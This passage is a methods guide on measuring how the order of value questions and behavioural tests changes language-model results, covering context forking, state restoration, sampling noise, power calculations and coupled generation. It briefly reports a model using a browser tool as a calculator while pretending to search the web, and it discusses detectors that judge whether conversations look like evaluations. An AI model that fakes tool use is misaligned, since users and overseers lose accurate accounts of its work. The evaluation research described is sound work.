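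Random ordering is also sensible when a product doesn't let researchers copy a conversation, or when they have many items and can't isolate each one. If a model answers 40 value questions in one conversation, a fixed order puts the same question after 39 others every time. Shuffling the order in each run keeps any one question from always being last, but carryover remains in the results.

Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, explains that testing the same person under every condition also has the benefit of removing differences between people from the statistical error. Branches from a single S have no such differences to remove, so an experimenter who can fork the context loses little by using isolated branches.

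Sometimes the average over orders is the quantity of interest. If half of a company's users ask the model about honesty before they show it a business plan, about 69% of all users would receive candid feedback, midway between the rates of 78% and 60% for the two orders.

### Reporting each order separately

A second model might endorse candor in 76% of statements and give candid feedback 60% of the time, whichever is measured first. Its gap would be 16 points in both orders and in the isolated branches. If a paper reported only averages, this model would get the same score as the model in the running example, whose isolated gap is almost twice as large and whose answers change with the order.

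The researcher should therefore publish the rate and number of runs for each measurement in each position, along with the isolated results. For forced-choice questions, the researcher should also split the results by option order. Readers can calculate an average from these figures, but they can't recover the 30 and the 2 from an average of 16.

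## Where should the fork be made, and what must be identical in every branch?

The researcher should fork the conversation just before the first measurement, from a context that represents the situation they want to describe. After that point, the branches should differ only in which measurements they contain and in what order. Copying the saved messages may not ensure this, because they often leave out things that affect the model's next reply, such as a date in a hidden system prompt or a file that an earlier run changed.

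### Choosing the starting state

A model may answer the same value question differently depending on whether it starts from an empty context, a product's system prompt or a long conversation. Geng and colleagues measured the effect of a long conversation by asking a model a question, giving it a task that filled its context, and then asking the question again. In one task, models from two developers debated a moral dilemma or a request that one of them had refused. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%.

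The researchers measured behavior in two ways. For some topics, they described a situation and asked what the model would do, for example as a city official deciding whether a street performance could go ahead without all its permits. For others, they gave the model simulated tools, for example to inspect an applicant's documents at a border checkpoint and then approve or deny entry. GPT-5-mini judged which position each action supported. GPT-5's behavior changed in 40.6% of the debate cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40.0%. Claude's actions changed more often than its statements.

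These measures are fairly rough. The judge counted turning away an applicant with missing documents as support for stricter immigration controls, but a model might do that simply because the rules require documents. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked twice with no debate in between.

Results can also depend on when the researcher forks a long conversation. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. A researcher who forks after two rounds could therefore find a different gap between statements and behavior than one who forks after ten, even with the same model and questions. Cutting the relevant passages out of S may not remove the context's influence. When Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most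 closely related to each question in the reading tasks, the shifts did not consistently shrink.

Long conversations also differ in their effects on a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models along a direction associated with their default assistant persona. All three drifted away from that persona in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, but Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to it in conversations about writing. To separate the effect of a history's length from that of its content, a researcher can borrow the design of *AMEL* (2026), which gave models the same test items either with no history or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The evenly split history shows the effect of length when the earlier answers favor neither side.

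An empty context is not a neutral baseline. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no framing or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the framing made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), compared with 3 of 30 (10%) for rewording the prompt and 8 of 150 (5%) for changing the temperature.

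Changing the framing had little effect on broad rankings, with an average correlation of 0.96 across 50 outcomes, but it did change particular trade-offs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when given no framing. The unframed prompt also moved all five models' country rankings toward the Global North, compared with each model's average over the five contexts. A test with no system prompt therefore measures the model in one particular context, which may be uncommon in practice.

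The starting states should be a sample of the situations that the claim is about. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI drew user messages at random from real ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation through that message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict whether kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common after the new model's release. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% when they used a set of deliberately difficult prompts instead.

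Real conversations also look less like tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified only 5.38% of them as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard evaluations. An experiment on order effects loses some of this realism because it asks questions that few users ask, such as whether the model values candor.

To study candor in a business-advice product, a researcher could draw conversations at random from its logs, cut each one just before the user presents a plan, and run all four sets of branches from every cut. Outside researchers rarely have such logs. Williams and colleagues also made predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data.

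### What to save and restore

Even with representative conversations, predictions can be wrong if the model runs in a different environment from the real product. Williams and colleagues split the error in their GPT-5.4 predictions into a part due to using older conversations and a part due to differences between their test setup and the real product. The setup differences caused most of the largest errors. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web, but the actual rate was 35.2. If the setup had matched the product exactly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

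An experimenter should save the following items and restore them in every branch:

| What to restore | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Messages, with their order and speaker labels | One branch lacks a turn that would have influenced the reply |
| Hidden system text | Two prompts look identical to the researcher but differ for the model |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | The model can see why it gave an earlier answer in one branch but not in another |
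| Memory features (preferably off) | The question about candor leaks from one branch into the next |
| Model version | An update halfway through the experiment looks like carryover |
| Sampling settings, reasoning effort and length limits | Feedback is more varied, better considered or cut short in one branch |
| Tool outputs | The same web search returns different facts about the business |
| Files, running programs and databases | A branch begins with changes that another branch made |
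| The simulated user's instructions and state | The user in one branch already knows something that the other has yet to learn |

Researchers need to save the model's earlier reasoning and decide whether to keep it in the context, since some services drop reasoning after each turn and others keep it. Suppose the model reasons at length about why candor matters before it answers the value question. If that reasoning is still in the context when the model gives feedback, carryover includes the effects of both the reasoning and the answer. Researchers should usually use the same setting as the product in every branch.

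### Hidden dates

Chat software often inserts the current date into the system prompt without showing it to the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine open models with dates throughout 2024, changing nothing else. On multiple-choice questions that did not depend on the date, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. On math problems, the difference reached 14 points. The researchers suggest that longer answers are more sensitive because the date can change an early token, which the rest of the answer builds on.

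These figures compare the extremes of a year, so two ordinary days would usually differ by less. For Llama 3.1 8B on one general-knowledge test, changing the date shifted accuracy about as much as reordering the answer options did.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API with an empty system prompt, but the model still had access to the date. Over one week in December 2025, its scores varied by up to 4 points. They ran every test twice each day and got identical scores both times, so ordinary randomness is an unlikely explanation. They attribute the variation to the date, although any other daily change on OpenAI's servers would look the same.

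If a researcher ran the isolated branches on Monday and the elicitation-first branches on Tuesday, the estimate of carryover would include the effect of the date. There is no simple correction, because a date that raised one model's accuracy was about as likely to lower another's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date or, failing that, fixing and reporting it. If a hosted service allows neither, the researcher can run all four sets of branches on the same day in random order, so that the date affects them equally on average.

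### Snapshots of files, tools and services

When the behavioral test involves tools, the researcher has to copy the environment as well as the conversation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a system that does this for simulated customer-service conversations. Just before each user turn, the system saves the dialogue, the agent's internal notes, the simulated user's state, the tools' database, who speaks next, and the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random draws). To start a branch, it loads all of this, resets the tools to match, and continues with a different user message.

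In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation but has no proof of insurance, and the agent does not cancel it. In another branch from the same point, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the reservation even though the airline's record shows no insurance. If the system had restored only the dialogue, the reservation could already have been cancelled when the next branch started.

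Saving the state just before a user turn suits an experiment on order, because both the value question and the behavioral test arrive as user messages, but two features of the system need changing. It searches for user messages likely to alter the agent's behavior, so the failure rate in its branches does not estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary users. It also restores the random seed, which is useful for checking a restore, but resampling requires a new seed for each run because restoring the same seed 200 times may produce the same reply 200 times.

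More complicated environments need more complete snapshots. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saved whole containers (isolated environments for running software), including the memory of a running browser, and started several branches from one snapshot. A screenshot or the browser's stored data would have captured only part of this state. Outside services are harder to restore because they keep their own records. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. None of the four container and sandbox tools they compared could restore remote services. Their system records how to reverse each supported change, for example by keeping the original contents of any database row the agent edits.

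Some actions have no such remedy. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to a supplier. If it then returns to the saved state to consider a second supplier, the payment authorization still stands, and the agent may ask for approval again or pay twice. In an experiment, it is safest to give each branch its own simulated copy of every service it can change.

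If no copy is available, another language model can make up plausible tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then asked a second model which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of this material, that figure was 11.6%.

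### Replaying or simulating the user

If the behavioral test ends with the model's first reply, the researcher doesn't need further user messages. For a longer test, these messages can come from a recorded conversation, or a simulated user can write them in response to the model.

Recorded user messages may no longer fit if the model's earlier replies differ from the original ones. Suppose the user originally received mild praise and answered, "Great, I'll quit my job on Monday." In an elicitation-first branch, the model may have just told the user that the plan will lose money. *Tokengeist* (2026) gives an idea of how often such mismatches occur. It copied user messages and tool results from recorded conversations and had a model regenerate every assistant turn. In 16.4% to 20.2% of those turns, the model needed an extra instruction about whether to call a tool or reply in text. Typically,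 it had tried to call a tool where the original assistant had asked the user for missing information.

A simulated user can adapt to what the model does. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions with coding agents. For each session, they extracted what the user wanted and would accept, and what led the user to make or drop each request. For example, if the original user complained that the agent had saved a code change too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also saves a change too early.

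Simulated users also make mistakes. In about half of the replays the researchers checked, their simulator asked at least once for extra work that the real user had never requested, such as another review. An alternative simulator chose when to send messages from a script based on the recording. In 96.1% of its replays, it passively accepted the agent's work or told the agent to carry on at least once, often because no scripted message fitted.

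If the user's later messages are replayed, carryover is the effect of the value question with those messages held fixed. If the user is simulated, carryover also includes any effect that comes through the user's reactions. For example, the question about candor might make the model's first reply blunter, the user might then push back, and the model might soften its advice. Simulation is closer to a real conversation if the simulator reacts as real users do. Replay isolates the model's part in the change, but only while the recorded messages still make sense.

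The researcher also has to decide whether the simulated user can see the value question. If it can, the question may lead it to ask for franker feedback, and the change would then come from the simulator rather than the model under test. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the simulator's freedom in a different way. One language model assesses the reply, fixed rules decide what the user does next, and a language model then words the message. Two replies with the same consequences for the user's goal therefore lead to the same kind of response, even if their wording differs.

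### Checking the restore

The most direct check is an unedited replay, which means regenerating a branch from the fork point with nothing changed and comparing it with the original. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) used this check on a committee of five AI agents that discussed health-care financing for 20 rounds. Each agent's message became part of the context for the next agent. The agents ran on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which always output the most likely token. Before changing anything, the researchers regenerated a message and compared it with the original token by token. They also continued the discussion from 16 unchanged copies, and all 16 reproduced every later message and the committee's final state.

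An exact replay doesn't test whether small errors in the restored state matter, so the researchers next made small and large changes to the model's internal activity. At points where the two most likely tokens were close, the text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of trials. Where the most likely token had a clear lead, the text never changed in the main experiment. The researchers then continued 15 discussions in which the text had changed at one of these close points, and three ended in a different decision. A difference of one token can therefore affect a decision many turns later, but these results don't show how often a faulty restore would matter, because the changes were artificial and the cases were selected.

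If an experiment uses sampling, the researcher can check the restore by always choosing the most likely token or by fixing the seed, then turn ordinary sampling back on. After that, replies will vary even if the restore is perfect. The replay should also include both the value question and the behavioral test, because a researcher who replays only the value question won't notice if a file needed for the behavioral test is missing.

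With open weights, the researcher can keep the exact model, read the full prompt it receives, and control the seed and the hardware. They can also compare next-token probabilities at the fork. This is a stricter check than comparing text, because a small difference in the prompt may change the probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

A hosted service may hide its system text, the model's full reasoning, updates to the model and how it groups requests. The route to the model can also affect results, as it did for the position lock that Won and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher can request a dated model version where one exists, save every request and response, and use the same route throughout.

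Outputs may never match exactly on such a service, but the researcher can compare rates, for example by running the same isolated branches at the beginning and end of the experiment. If the share of candid feedback changes by more than sampling noise can explain, something on the server has probably changed, though the researcher may not be able to find out what.

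## How is an order effect told apart from sampling noise?

The researcher has to measure how much results vary when the order stays the same, then check whether the difference between orders is larger than that variation could produce. Comparing one transcript from each order isn't enough, because two transcripts can differ even when the order is the same. In the running example, 60% of the feedback in the isolated branches is candid, so two runs of the isolated branch would produce one candid reply and one that isn't 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4, because either reply can be the candid one).

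Single transcripts are also a poor way to detect a real effect. If the question raises the share of candid feedback from 60% to 78%, one run of each branch will show the expected contrast (a candid reply only after the question) 31% of the time, the reverse contrast 13% of the time, and no contrast 56% of the time.

### An interval for the difference

With 200 runs per branch, the researcher can calculate a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. For a share p estimated from n independent runs, the squared standard error is p(1-p)/n, and the squared standard errors of two separate sets of runs add up:

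```
standard error = sqrt(0.78 x 0.22 / 200 + 0.60 x 0.40 / 200) = 0.045
95% interval   = 18 +/- 1.96 x 4.5 = about 9 to 27 points
```

Across many repeats of the experiment, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true carryover. This interval excludes zero, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the 18 points, though the true effect could plausibly be half as large. With 10 runs per branch, the standard error would be about 20 points, more than the effect. Carryover onto statements is -10 points, with a standard error of 3.5 and an interval from about -17 to -3.

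The researcher can narrow the first interval without new runs by pooling the opening feedback from the behavior-first branches with the isolated feedback. The 60% baseline is then computed from 400 replies, and the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

Before combining the two sets, the researcher should check that they agree. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of comparison a null test. To study whether further training had changed how models behave, Kaplan first took two independent samples from each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Similarly, a researcher who tests 40 different values for carryover should expect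 about two apparent effects even if order never matters.

In the running example, two sets of 200 replies with a true rate of 60% could easily differ by up to 10 points, so only a larger gap would point to a mistake in the setup.

### How many runs a small effect needs

The chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size is its power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning comparisons between models, and a simple version of it works for branches from one starting state. To detect a rise in candid feedback from 60% to 65%, the researcher needs:

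```
draws per branch = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 x (0.65 x 0.35 + 0.60 x 0.40) / 0.05^2
                 = about 1,470
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many draws. Detecting a rise from 60% to 78% takes only about 100 draws.

The same numbers can be used to find the smallest change a finished experiment could reliably detect. Kaplan calculates this as 2.8 standard errors, which is about 13 points for 200 draws per branch and a baseline of 60%. An experiment of this size would detect a 5-point effect less than one time in five. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect, because the interval excludes zero only if the observed difference is at least 9 or 10 points.

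In Kaplan's study, one effect may have shrunk on retesting because it was chosen for its size. In a small preliminary run, training on harmful medical advice lowered the share of acceptable answers about self-interest by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that topic for the main study partly because the drop was so clear. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points, and Kaplan notes that some shrinkage is normal when a measure is chosen this way.

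Precision also depends on the baseline rate, because a rate near 0% or 100% varies less from sample to sample. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points when a model gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time. For models that gave it 63% to 85% of the time, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points.

A small observed difference doesn't establish that order has no effect. Suppose feedback were candid in 60% of one set of 200 draws and 61% of the other. The 90% interval for the difference would run from about -7 to +9 points, so carryover of up to 9 points would still be plausible. Kaplan reports this kind of figure, called an equivalence bound, whenever a comparison shows no change. Ruling out effects larger than 5 points in either direction would take about 520 draws per branch, even if the observed difference were zero.

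### One starting state or many

These figures all describe carryover from a single starting state, S. In the running example, S contains a short system prompt, and the test uses one business plan. With 10,000 draws per branch, the researcher would know the carryover for that prompt and plan to within about 1.3 points, but would still know almost nothing about how carryover varies between plans, or between an empty context and a long conversation.

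To make a general claim, the researcher has to sample starting states as well as replies. If they use S starting states (here S is a number) and draw K replies per branch from each, the variance of the estimated average effect is:

```
Var(effect) = T/S + (p1(1-p1) + p0(1-p0)) / (SK)
```

T is the variance of the true effect across starting states, and p1 and p0 are the shares of candid feedback with and without the value question. More draws per state shrink only the second term, while more states shrink both.

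Suppose the true carryover averages 18 points and has a standard deviation of 15 points across states, so that it is between 3 and 33 points in most of them. T is then 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. Using 78% and 60% as rough values for p1 and p0 in every state gives these standard errors for the average effect:

| Starting states | Draws per state in each branch | Total draws per branch | Standard error (points) |
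|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.8 |

Increasing the draws from one state from 200 to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 200 draws over 50 states cuts it by two-thirds. A researcher with only one state can't discover that the standard error is 15 points, because T can't be estimated from a single state. They would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points from the 10,000 draws and publish an interval far too narrow for a general claim.

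Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem with prompt wording and the choice of scoring model. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the variation they left out stayed the same size. An experiment on order has this problem if all 200 states use the same wording of the value question.

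Studies differ on how much repeated draws help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore made the comparisons much more sensitive. Messing, however, found that asking each question of a general-knowledge test three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on more questions and wordings.

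The formula is consistent with both findings. Wang's benchmarks have a fixed number of questions, so only more answers can reduce the noise. When new questions are available, adding them is better than drawing more answers because it reduces both terms. The same should hold for starting states, if preparing another one takes few resources. The researcher still needs at least two replies per branch from each state to separate T from sampling noise.

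Calculating the effect within each state before averaging also reduces noise, because it removes the differences between states. Wang's comparisons of models illustrate how much this can matter. On a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignored which problem each score came from. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

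### Resampling whole states

A common mistake is to treat every reply as independent. With 50 states and 40 draws from each, applying the simple formula to all 2,000 replies per branch gives a standard error of 1.4 points, when the correct figure is 2.6. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way and reports that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, standard errors were three times as large when they allowed for the grouping by passage.

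A bootstrap avoids the mistake if it resamples whole states. The researcher lists the 50 states, each with all its replies from both branches. A program then picks 50 states from the list at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average effect. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Kaplan resamples whole questions in the same way, so that six wordings of one question don't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

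The method becomes unreliable with few states. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the statistical advice on grouped data and reports a usual minimum of about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

### Replaying a conversation without the edit

The branches discussed so far were all newly generated, but researchers often start from a recorded conversation that went badly. They might find a transcript in which the model flattered a user, delete an earlier turn, regenerate the rest and get candid feedback. The deletion may have caused the change, but the model might also have been candid on a second attempt with nothing deleted. Researchers can measure how often that happens by replaying the conversation repeatedly without the edit. They can also use these replays to check that a saved state was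 restored correctly.

Without an unedited replay as a control, choosing failed transcripts makes almost any edit look helpful. In the running example, 80 of the 200 isolated replies are not candid. Suppose the researcher takes those 80 conversations, makes an edit that has no effect, and regenerates the feedback. The model is still candid 60% of the time, so about 48 of the 80 new replies will be candid, compared with none of the originals. The edit appears to have raised candor by 60 percentage points. If the researcher had chosen the 120 candid replies, the same edit would appear to have lowered candor by 40 points. Replaying the 80 conversations without the edit would also give about 48 candid replies, which would show that the edit did nothing.

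In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks such as writing code or solving math problems, either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Models generally did worse when the instruction came in pieces. To test whether the models' own earlier replies contributed to this, the researchers used a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and replayed the remaining recorded user messages while the model wrote new replies. They then scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

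The experiment used 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. For tasks scored as right or wrong, this meant it had succeeded with the complete instruction and failed in the conversation. Editing one reply at a time gave 1,440 usable branches. On average, the edits raised the score by 0.148 over the recorded outcomes (95% interval 0.116 to 0.180).

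Some of this gain could come from regeneration alone, because a conversation with a recorded score of 0 can only stay the same or improve. The researchers therefore ran an unedited replay for 40 conversations with one of the models, Qwen3-14B. For each of 219 edits, they generated one new continuation with the edit and one with the original reply, then compared their scores. The edited version scored higher in 57 cases, the same in 127 and lower in 35. The average gain, with each conversation weighted equally, was 0.0847 (interval 0.0270 to 0.1543).

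The edits therefore had some effect beyond that of a second attempt, at least for this model. The 0.063 difference between 0.148 and 0.0847 can't be attributed to regeneration, because the two averages come from different sets of conversations, and the larger set includes four other models.

Li and colleagues also report that 76 of 157 conversations with right-or-wrong tasks (48.4%) had at least one edit that turned failure into success. This figure is harder to interpret because each conversation had about six edits, and so about six chances to succeed. If regenerating without an edit succeeded one time in ten, and the attempts were independent, 47% of conversations would have at least one success in six attempts. The real rate for unedited replays may be much lower, but the 48.4% figure has no control in which each conversation was replayed as many times without edits.

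Another way to avoid the problem is to choose conversations without regard to their outcome. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues replaced all of the model's earlier replies in 2,973 conversations, including successful ones, and regenerated only the final answer. The average gain over the recorded scores was 0.027. Regeneration alone should not raise the average in such a set, because it includes both lucky and unlucky outcomes. When they made the same edit in the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, the gain over an unedited replay was 0.358. Differences in model and tasks may explain part of this gap. But an unedited replay corrects only for the effect of a second attempt, and the effect of an edit may still be much larger in selected conversations than in ordinary ones.

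Experimenters should sample several continuations from both the edited and unedited versions of the context. To test an explanation for why an AI agent failed a task, *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces the action that supposedly caused the failure. It samples five new continuations after the replacement and five after the original action, and calls the second set a "paired placebo". The placebo includes both the agent's chance of recovering by itself and any effect of being restarted.

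Researchers can also redraw the original turn instead of keeping it, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does. If the recorded conversation begins with the value question, keeping the model's answer shows how the feedback varies after that answer. Redrawing the answer adds the variation between answers. The control should keep or redraw the turn depending on what the researcher wants to measure.

Experimenters can choose a fork point because of what happened after it, provided they leave the recorded outcome out of the estimate. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove in *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that the average over new continuations is then unbiased for that fork point, if the saved state is restored correctly. The 80 flattering transcripts can therefore supply fork points, as long as both sides of the comparison use new continuations.

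### Why temperature 0 is not a solution

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the noise. Li and colleagues used that setting throughout and still got different results when they repeated their edits. From each of 60 conversations, they took the edit with the largest effect and ran it two more times. In all three runs, 43 of the 60 edits (71.7%) stayed in the same category (helpful, harmful or no change). This figure may not apply to other edits, because these were chosen for their large effects on the first run.

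Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that performs its calculations the same way however many requests the server is handling, all 1,000 replies were identical. Such software is slower, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version. LMSYS's version can also make replies repeatable at higher temperatures by giving each request its own seed.

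Hardware can also affect results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% at temperature 0, depending on the type and number of processors and how many requests they handled together.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the token probabilities behind such differences. They ran the same prompts 50 times alongside a varying set of other requests, using four open models on four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. This happens because of how software converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. If a token has only one competitor, a small change in its raw score might move its probability from 0.5 to 0.525, but the same change would move a probability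 of 0.99 only to 0.991.

Close decisions are therefore the least repeatable, and an experiment on order effects will probably include many of them. This variation occurs at every temperature, but it should mostly average out over many runs unless the researcher runs one set of branches when the server is busy and another when it is quiet. Fu and colleagues found larger variations when the processor handled more requests at once, which is another reason to run the branches in random order.

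Running the model at temperature 0 doesn't measure the size of an order effect, even if the replies are perfectly repeatable, because it shows only which answer is more likely. Suppose the model has to call the plan either "weak" or "promising", and the value question raises the probability of "weak" from 60% to 78%. At temperature 0, the reply is always "weak" in both branches, so carryover appears to be zero rather than 18 points. If the question raised the probability from 45% to 55%, the reply would change from always "promising" to always "weak", and carryover would appear to be 100 points rather than 10.

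Using many starting states doesn't fix this. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across questions. The average score rises from 67% at the normal temperature to 75% at temperature 0, because every probability above one-half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The variance between questions also becomes about five times as large. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the researcher wants to study the model at the new setting.

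### Getting more precision from the same number of runs

Kang's method reads the probability of a yes-or-no answer directly instead of sampling the answer. An isolated branch always has the same context, so this removes all sampling noise there without changing what the experiment measures.

In a behavior-first branch, the feedback still varies, so the researcher has to sample it and then read the probability of "yes" after each piece. Suppose that probability is 95% for half of the pieces and 65% for the other half, averaging 80%. With 200 runs, the standard error would be 2.8 points using sampled answers and 1.1 points using the probabilities. The method doesn't work for open-ended feedback or when the model reasons before answering, and some hosted services don't provide probabilities.

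A second method, coupled generation, works with longer replies. Two branches use the same random numbers to pick their tokens, so neither gets more favorable draws.

The choice between "weak" and "promising" shows why this helps. Suppose the software says "weak" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of that word. Without the value question the cutoff is 0.60, and with it the cutoff is 0.78. If both branches use the same number, they give different answers only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.78:

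| | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" only after the value question | 31% of pairs | 18% of pairs |
| "Weak" only without the value question | 13% of pairs | 0% of pairs |
| Average effect | 18 points | 18 points |
| Standard error with 200 pairs | 4.5 points | 2.7 points |

The average effect is the same, but the standard error is 40% smaller, so the researcher would need about a third as many runs for the same precision. To get this benefit, they have to analyze the differences within pairs.

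Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, proved that sharing random numbers reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance. They tested the method by comparing different language models on benchmark questions. For two small Llama models answering computer science questions, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the difference equally accurately by 40%. The reduction was up to 75% for very similar models, and there was essentially none for very different models.

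None of these experiments concerned order effects. Two branches use the same model but have different contexts, so the researcher would need a pilot to see whether their scores are correlated when they share random numbers. The benefit may be small for long feedback, because once the two replies differ by a word, each later random number applies to a different sentence.

How often individual replies appear to change in the table depends on how the researcher pairs them. Only the isolated reply is "weak" in none of the pairs with shared random numbers and in 13% of those with separate random numbers, though the model and the average effect are the same. The zero count therefore doesn't prove that the value question never makes the model less candid.

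Researchers usually share random numbers between two branches by giving both the same seed. But in an elicitation-first branch, the model's answer to the value question uses up the first numbers in the sequence. The researcher should therefore reset the seed just before the feedback so that both replies start from the same number.

Each pair also needs its own seed. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a model answered a whole set of multiple-choice questions with one seed. The shared random numbers pushed all the answers toward the same letters, and the proportions of A, B, C and D varied 11.8 times as much between repetitions as they would have if the answers had been independent. If a researcher used one seed for all 50 starting states, the sampling noise would be correlated across states, and resampling them as though they were independent could give an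 interval that is too narrow.

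## What do same-context pairs measure that fresh-context pairs do not?

Same-context pairs include any influence of the first measurement on the second, while fresh-context pairs reflect only the model's weights and the text in S. In the running example, statements and feedback agree in 76% of elicitation-first pairs but only 58% of fresh-context pairs.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

A pair agrees if the model endorses candor and gives candid feedback, or does neither. In the isolated branches, 90% of statements endorse candor and 60% of feedback is candid. Neither reply can affect the other, so the researcher can multiply the shares without matching up individual replies:

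```
fresh-context agreement = 0.9 x 0.6 + 0.1 x 0.4 = 58%
```

This agreement doesn't require any connection between what the model says and what it does. If the model endorsed candor 95% of the time and gave candid feedback 95% of the time, about 90% of fresh-context pairs would agree.

The 200 elicitation-first runs divide as follows:

| | Candid feedback | Feedback not candid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement endorses candor | 144 (72%) | 36 (18%) |
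| Statement does not endorse candor | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) |

Agreement is 72% plus 4%, or 76%, which is 18 points higher than in fresh-context pairs. Most of the increase comes from the higher rate of candid feedback after the value question (78% instead of 60%). To see how much, the researcher can shuffle the 200 pieces of feedback and match each one with a statement from a random run. Agreement would then average 0.9 x 0.78 + 0.1 x 0.22, or 72.4%, so the higher rate accounts for 14.4 of the 18 points.

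The other 3.6 points come from a link between each answer and the feedback that followed it. Feedback was candid in 80% of runs with an endorsement (144 of 180) and 60% of runs without one (12 of 20). This link is uncertain because only 20 runs lacked an endorsement, and the 95% interval for the 20-point difference is about -2 to +42 points.

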